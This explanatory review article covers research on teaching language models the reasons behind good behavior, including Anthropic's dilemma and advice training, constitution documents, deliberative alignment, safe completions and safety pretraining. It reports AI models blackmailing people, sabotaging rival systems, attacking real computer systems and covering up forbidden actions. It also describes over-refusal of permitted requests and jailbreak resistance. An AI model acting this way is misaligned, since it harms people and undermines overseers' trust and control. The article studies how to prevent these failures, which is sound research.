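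The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both now old models. Anthropic pretrained them before it published the tests, so their pretraining data couldn't have included descriptions of the tests. Safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted mostly of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar situations the models relied on what they had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

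The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas resembling the tests, using only transcripts in which the model had behaved well. They then generated new answers with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training the model on the new answers, which discussed ethics more. The table shows the average rate of misbehavior on the three tests.

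| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, plain answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, reasoned answers | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, reasoned answers, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behavior removed only a third of the misbehavior, although the training cases closely resembled the tests. Training on reasoned answers worked much better. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, because some of the comparisons gave results similar to the original ones when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts. But this didn't control for the length of the answers, and the plain answers also contained some reasons. In one, the model declined to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its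 integrity. The comparison is therefore between less and more ethical reasoning, and the extra instructions may have improved the reasoned answers in other ways.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model advises them. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defense system should be able to affect without human approval. The model leaves the number to operations staff and executives, explains why they should decide it, and suggests letting the system act alone only when its actions are easy to reverse.

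Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas. This is hard to explain if the model stored each situation separately, because the advice data contain no examples of an AI agent resisting temptation. The transfer resembles emergent alignment, in which training on harassment also made models refuse other kinds of harm.

The training situations in the advice data were new, but the researchers chose the principles behind them to fit the tests. They began by describing to a model the misbehavior they were worried about and asking it for the relevant principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave.

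Advice wasn't enough by itself either. Claude drafted each answer under instructions to follow the constitution, then rewrote it using the relevant passage. Without the rewriting step, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time, barely less than the original 22%. The drafts probably gave reasons too, so the benefit of rewriting seems to come from better reasons or some other quality it added. A cleaner test would compare training on the rewritten answers with training on equally long and careful ones that recommend the same actions without explaining them.

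### Success on the test and elsewhere

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covered many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests nearly eliminated misbehavior on the tests but did not reduce it on the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior.

The larger set of dilemmas apparently contained the reasoned answers. If so, including reasons didn't guarantee wide generalization when all the situations were alike. A model can learn from such data not to blackmail or sabotage anyone in this kind of story, but learn little about how to behave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had also trained on dilemmas like these, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

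Varied training data can help even when it contains no additional reasons. In another experiment, the researchers kept the users' harmful requests the same but added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The tools were useless for the requests, and the model never had to act as an agent. Reinforcement learning on the mixture still reduced misbehavior on the agent tests somewhat faster than training on the simple chats alone. The original chats may have taught the model a surface rule about the setting, to behave well only when no tools were present.

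### Documents about character

A model can also learn reasons from text that isn't a conversation. Kutasov and colleagues took pretrained models and trained them on generated documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories in which AIs behave well. They then trained the models briefly on ordinary chats. A large, carefully constructed set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described characters setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult everyday conversations.

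The researchers worried that a model might memorize the constitution without acting on it. Among their experimental models, those that recalled it better also blackmailed less. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out memorization, because training on more documents could improve recall and behavior separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, and the gap persisted in Opus 4.5. A model may therefore learn things about Claude's character without applying them to itself.

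These experiments isolate the effect of reasons less well than the ones with dilemmas. The comparison models were not trained on any of the documents, and the blackmail rate kept falling as the documents increased to about 350 million tokens, so the amount of text clearly mattered. Adding about 12,000 stories reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories described the characters' reasons, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

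*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison. Midtraining is training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. One model was trained on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by support for American products. Both then received identical fine-tuning on those preferences. Each model's preferences generalized beyond cheese in line with the value in its documents.

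Because the fine-tuning examples were the same, their length and variety can't explain the difference, so the documents must have influenced which rule each model learned. This is good evidence that reasons affect the direction of generalization, but weaker evidence about whether models generalize more widely with reasons than without them. A taste in cheese is also much easier to change than behavior that developers reinforce throughout training.

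### How long and how far the effects last

Even if documents give a model the right values, later training may weaken them. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model. The versions trained on documents about the constitution behaved better than the others at the start and throughout the training. But the reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness. Training the models only to write code or use software would have been a harder test, because that kind of training is the least likely to reinforce good behavior.

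OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much weaker effects. Documents about misaligned AIs made a model less aligned in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behavior, models trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned ones. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they do show that explaining good behavior in documents doesn't reliably produce it.

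Anthropic's researchers have become cautious too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. It also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

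Lindsey's judgment is part of an explanation of research priorities, so it is a different kind of evidence from a controlled experiment, but it draws on experience with much newer models in more varied use. The two accounts are compatible if reasons improve generalization without making it reliable. Three fictional dilemmas and an automated audit cover few of the situations an agent will meet, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behavior that their tests would miss.

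Training for behaviors such as honesty can also generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. Each attempt trained a model for only about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used in their search, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

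Brief training can therefore improve honesty beyond the cases used to measure progress. But the study wasn't designed to compare training with and without reasons, and the agents could change both the method and the data. Anthropic also says it didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Reasoning about written rules

Developers can give a model the rules and train it to reason about them, instead of leaving it to infer the reasons from examples. OpenAI introduced this method, called deliberative alignment, for its o-series reasoning models in December 2024. A model first answers safety-related prompts that include the relevant policy. Developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model to reproduce both the reasoning and the answers, before training it further with reinforcement learning.

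*Deliberative Alignment* (2024) reports that its method made models more resistant to jailbreaks, reduced false refusals and improved generalization to unfamiliar cases. Models trained this way also write out more reasoning before they answer. This can reduce false refusals even without training, so the gains may not come only from knowing the rules.

A model that reasons explicitly about rules can still be influenced by surface cues. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One was worded like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other began by asking how to light the charge, and o3 refused, reasoning that its policy required it to.

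The policy may have been part of the problem. Under OpenAI's earlier rules on wrongdoing, models had to decide whether the prompt sought advice or instructions. A model that applied this rule faithfully would still respond differently depending on how a user phrased the request, so teaching reasons helps only if the reasons concern the harm itself.

OpenAI then changed what it rewarded. With "safe completion", a model tries to be as helpful as it can without giving dangerous details. During reinforcement learning, each answer to a safety-related prompt earns

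reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. As an illustration, usable instructions for a weapon might score 1 × 0 = 0, a stock refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal that suggests a useful, harmless alternative 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model can no longer earn a high reward just by deciding correctly that it should refuse.

To isolate the effect of the training method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The versions had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, but one learned to refuse and the other learned safe completion. Each version answered each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users four times.

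The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either harmless or harmful purposes, and about equally safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal acts. Its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful than the other version's. People who compared the two versions without seeing OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the other version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

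The automated helpfulness scores are less informative. On malicious prompts, safe completion raised them by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. But a plain refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores 2, so some of the gain comes from a change in style.

This study compares two kinds of safety training and controls well for other differences, but it doesn't compare training with and without reasons. Both versions probably learned to reason about written policies, since OpenAI's o-series models normally do. Training rewarded one version for making the right decision about a request and the other for giving a safe and useful answer. The better results on dual-use prompts suggest that rewarding safe and useful answers ties behavior more closely to harm, as the concept account requires. But the prompts came from familiar categories, such as illegal acts and hate speech,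 so the study doesn't test whether safe completion carries over to unseen kinds of harm.

### Putting safety into pretraining

If safety behavior is fragile because it is rare, making it common from the start of training should help. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining* with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite the milder harmful ones to explain their context and risks. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request and says why. They then turned those conversations into articles that teach the same moral lessons.

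All the models later received nearly the same fine-tuning, which included refusals, and afterward almost none complied with harmful requests. The differences appeared after further training on grade-school math problems. The table shows how often harmful prompts succeeded after this training.

| Pretraining data | Successful harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
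| Rewritten harmful pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal conversations added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Removing harmful material made the models less safe, perhaps because they had less chance to learn to recognize harm. The full method also marked unsafe passages with a warning tag during pretraining, which lowered the rate to about 8%.

Maini and colleagues report that the refusal conversations lowered the rate by 8.5 percentage points and the moral lessons lowered it by 5.1. These figures don't support their claim that the lessons brought the largest gain, which they interpret as a move from following rules to reasoning. The conversations already explained why the requests were harmful, so the lessons weren't the first data to give reasons. Each step also added more text in a new format.

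The study doesn't separate the effect of seeing safety data earlier from the effect of seeing more of it either. When the researchers used the warning tags only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%, nearly four times as high as with the full method. But that model was also pretrained without the rewritten pages, the refusals and the moral lessons. To measure the effect of timing, the researchers would have needed to train two models on the same safety data, one during pretraining and the other afterward.

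Safety pretraining seems to make refusal more durable, at least in small models. Adding examples could have this effect by moving refusal out of the long tail, even if the model learned no general rule, because common exceptions such as "went" are durable too. The refusal conversations covered malware, fraud, harassment and other standard categories, so a model could have learned each category thoroughly from its own examples. To find out whether the model had learned something more general, researchers would have to leave one category out of all the safety data and test the model on that category after the math training.
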